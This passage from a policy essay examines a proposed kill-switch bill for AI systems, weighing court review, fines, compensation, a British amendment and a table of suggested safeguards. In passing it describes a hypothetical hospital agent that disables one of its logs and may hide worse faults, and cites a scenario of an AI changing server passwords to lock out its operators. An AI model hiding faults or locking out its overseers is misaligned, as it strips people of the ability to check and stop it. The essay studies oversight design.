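The bill doesn't require the company to wait until day 60, so it could ask a court on day 1 to suspend the order temporarily. Anthropic made that request in its Pentagon case and lost. Without a suspension, the company would have lost about $288 million in revenue by day 210, and the bill provides no compensation even if the judges cancel the order. The company could hardly defy the order in the meantime, because fines of $20 million a day would exceed its annual revenue from the agent after 25 days.

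Under the bill, the hospitals would get a warning but no right to petition the Secretary or appeal. The Secretary might have been right, since an agent that turns off one log may have hidden something worse. But nobody outside the executive branch would have had to check the Secretary's judgment until the court ruled.

### Speed, new weaknesses and delay

Requiring a hearing before every shutdown order could give an AI system time to do serious damage. Ackerman's scheme avoids that delay by letting the executive act first and justify itself within days. The need for speed can justify acting without a hearing on the first day, but it no longer does by the sixtieth. If a system could do irreparable harm in minutes, a government order would come too late even without a hearing, and the company's own ability to stop the system would matter most.

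Opponents also argue that shutdown powers create new weaknesses. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* calls a kill switch a backdoor that attackers could exploit. It compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip the next year. The commentary acknowledges that the comparison has limits, since the chip exposed private messages whereas a kill switch takes a service offline.

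The bill leaves the shutdown switch with the company, which can already turn off a service it runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June. A forged or mistaken order becomes more dangerous as banks, power grids and water systems come to depend on AI, because it could disrupt all of them. The bill requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but does not explicitly require this for an emergency order.

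An order to the company also could not shut down copies of a model that other people had already downloaded. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) imagines an AI that has changed its servers' passwords and locked out its operators, and dismisses such plots as science fiction. If this did happen, a legal order would achieve little unless the company had a separate way to cut the power and had practised using it.

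The third objection is that companies can use demands for safeguards to prevent any action. In early 1988, DuPont was still using doubts about the science to resist drastic cuts in CFCs. Deadlines reduce this problem if the law specifies what happens when someone misses one. The bill does this for the Secretary's reconsideration, but a missed deadline always favours the Secretary. If an order lapsed whenever a judge failed to confirm it in time, delay would help the company, so the judge should be able to extend the order briefly when the company has caused the delay.

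Safeguards should also match the harm that coercion could do. A large company can recover from a week offline, so it needs less protection beforehand than a researcher who might go to prison.

### Changes to the bill and rules for AI institutions

A British proposal contains some of the limits that the American bill lacks. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, would let a minister shut down AI systems or data centres in an emergency that poses a catastrophic risk. The minister would have to give Parliament reasons within seven days and try to arrange a debate. Data centres would have to hold regular emergency exercises. If officials stepped in to enforce the rules, the High Court could cancel their action or order compensation. ControlAI, the campaign group that published *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*,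 worked with Sobel on the proposal, so people who fear superintelligence can also accept limits on the power to stop it. But like the American bill, the amendment sets no time limit on a shutdown.

The changes below would strengthen the American bill. The middle column applies the same idea to companies and to safety institutes, the public bodies that test frontier models.

| Change to the bill | Equivalent rule for companies and institutes | Case behind it |
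|---|---|---|
| Require serious harm, or evidence that it is imminent, for a shutdown; let a failed independent test delay a release | Publish in advance which test results will stop a release | India's "internal disturbance" |
| Have an independent institute establish the facts | Institutes test models but do not order shutdowns | China's birth-planning commission, which sponsored the study of its own results |
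| Hold a hearing before a judge within three days of an order | Appoint a team to argue against each release, chosen by someone other than the executives | Carrie Buck's lawyer |
| Let customers and suspended users challenge an order | Put members of the public on safety boards, with access to the evidence | Cambridge's review board on gene splicing |
| End an order after seven days unless a judge confirms it, and the whole power after three years unless Congress renews it | Set an end date for every emergency restriction | The American emergency of 1979 |
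| Publish reasons within seven days, and give secret details to a committee with an opposition majority | Publish test results, and give security details to outside evaluators | The FBI's secret index |
| Protect employees who give evidence to Congress or the institute | Let staff speak to approved evaluators without asking permission | Justice Khanna's lost promotion |
| Pay compensation from the department's budget if a judge finds an order unjustified | Set aside money for users whom the company wrongly cuts off | Virginia's payments to sterilisation survivors |
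| Make this procedure the only federal route to a shutdown on safety grounds | Institutes refuse to act on secret or unwritten requests | The Justice Department's disregard of the 1950 detention law |

Independent fact-finding would take the most work to set up. America's testing centre is small and belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order. The centre would need more staff, and legal protection from the officials whose claims it checked.

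Congress should not vote on each shutdown order, because members could use the vote to punish or protect a particular company. A judge could instead require stronger proof as time passes, an adaptation of Ackerman's rising majorities. Reasonable grounds might be enough for the first week. After that the government would have to show that the danger was more likely than not, and after two months it would need clear and convincing evidence. Ackerman similarly suggests that judges examine detainees' cases more closely after the first two months.

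Under these rules the Secretary could still shut down the hospital agent on day 0 if there was evidence that it might soon do serious harm. By day 3 a judge would hear from the company, the hospitals and an institute that had read the agent's records. The shutdown would continue if those records showed that the agent had hidden dangerous faults elsewhere, but if they showed only a clumsy repair, the hospitals would have their system back within the week.
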